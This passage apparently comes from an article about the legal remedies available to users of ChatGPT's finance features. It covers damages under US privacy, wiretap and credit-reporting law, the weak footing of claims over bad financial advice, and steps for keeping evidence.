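Damages are harder to recover for privacy harms. Gramm-Leach-Bliley gives customers no right to sue, so they have to rely on regulators to enforce it. Customers who sue under other laws in federal court must show a concrete injury. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) involved 8,185 people whose credit files wrongly flagged them as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them seek damages over the flags, because TransUnion had not sent the others' files to outside businesses. A Finances user whose records leaked, but who could not show that anyone had misused them, might face a similar argument.

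California law sets damages in advance, so after certain breaches residents can claim between $107 and $799 each without proving a financial loss. The law's exemption for financial data does not remove this right. But the right applies only if the company failed to take reasonable security measures, and only to particular kinds of unencrypted information. These include an account number with the code needed to use it, medical information linked to a name, and an email address with its password. A list of transactions showing the last four digits of an account would not normally qualify, even if it revealed private details about someone's marriage.

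Other laws set damages for specific kinds of misuse. The federal wiretap law behind the lawsuit over ChatGPT's tracking code allows awards of $10,000 or more per person, if the plaintiffs can prove that it applies. The Fair Credit Reporting Act allows $100 to $1,000 for deliberate violations, which could include a company using an Experian report for something the customer had not authorised. Class actions often settle for much less per person, as Plaid's did.

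Users have the weakest legal claim when the harm comes from bad advice. OpenAI tells them that they are responsible for their own financial decisions, and without a fiduciary duty, users would have to prove something like deception or negligence. A user who saved too little because of a wrong estimate would probably recover nothing.

Anyone who suspects misuse should call the bank first, because the deadlines for reporting stolen payments are short. They should then export their ChatGPT data and take screenshots before disconnecting accounts or deleting chats. Deletion protects privacy but could remove the best evidence of what data ChatGPT held and what responses it gave them.
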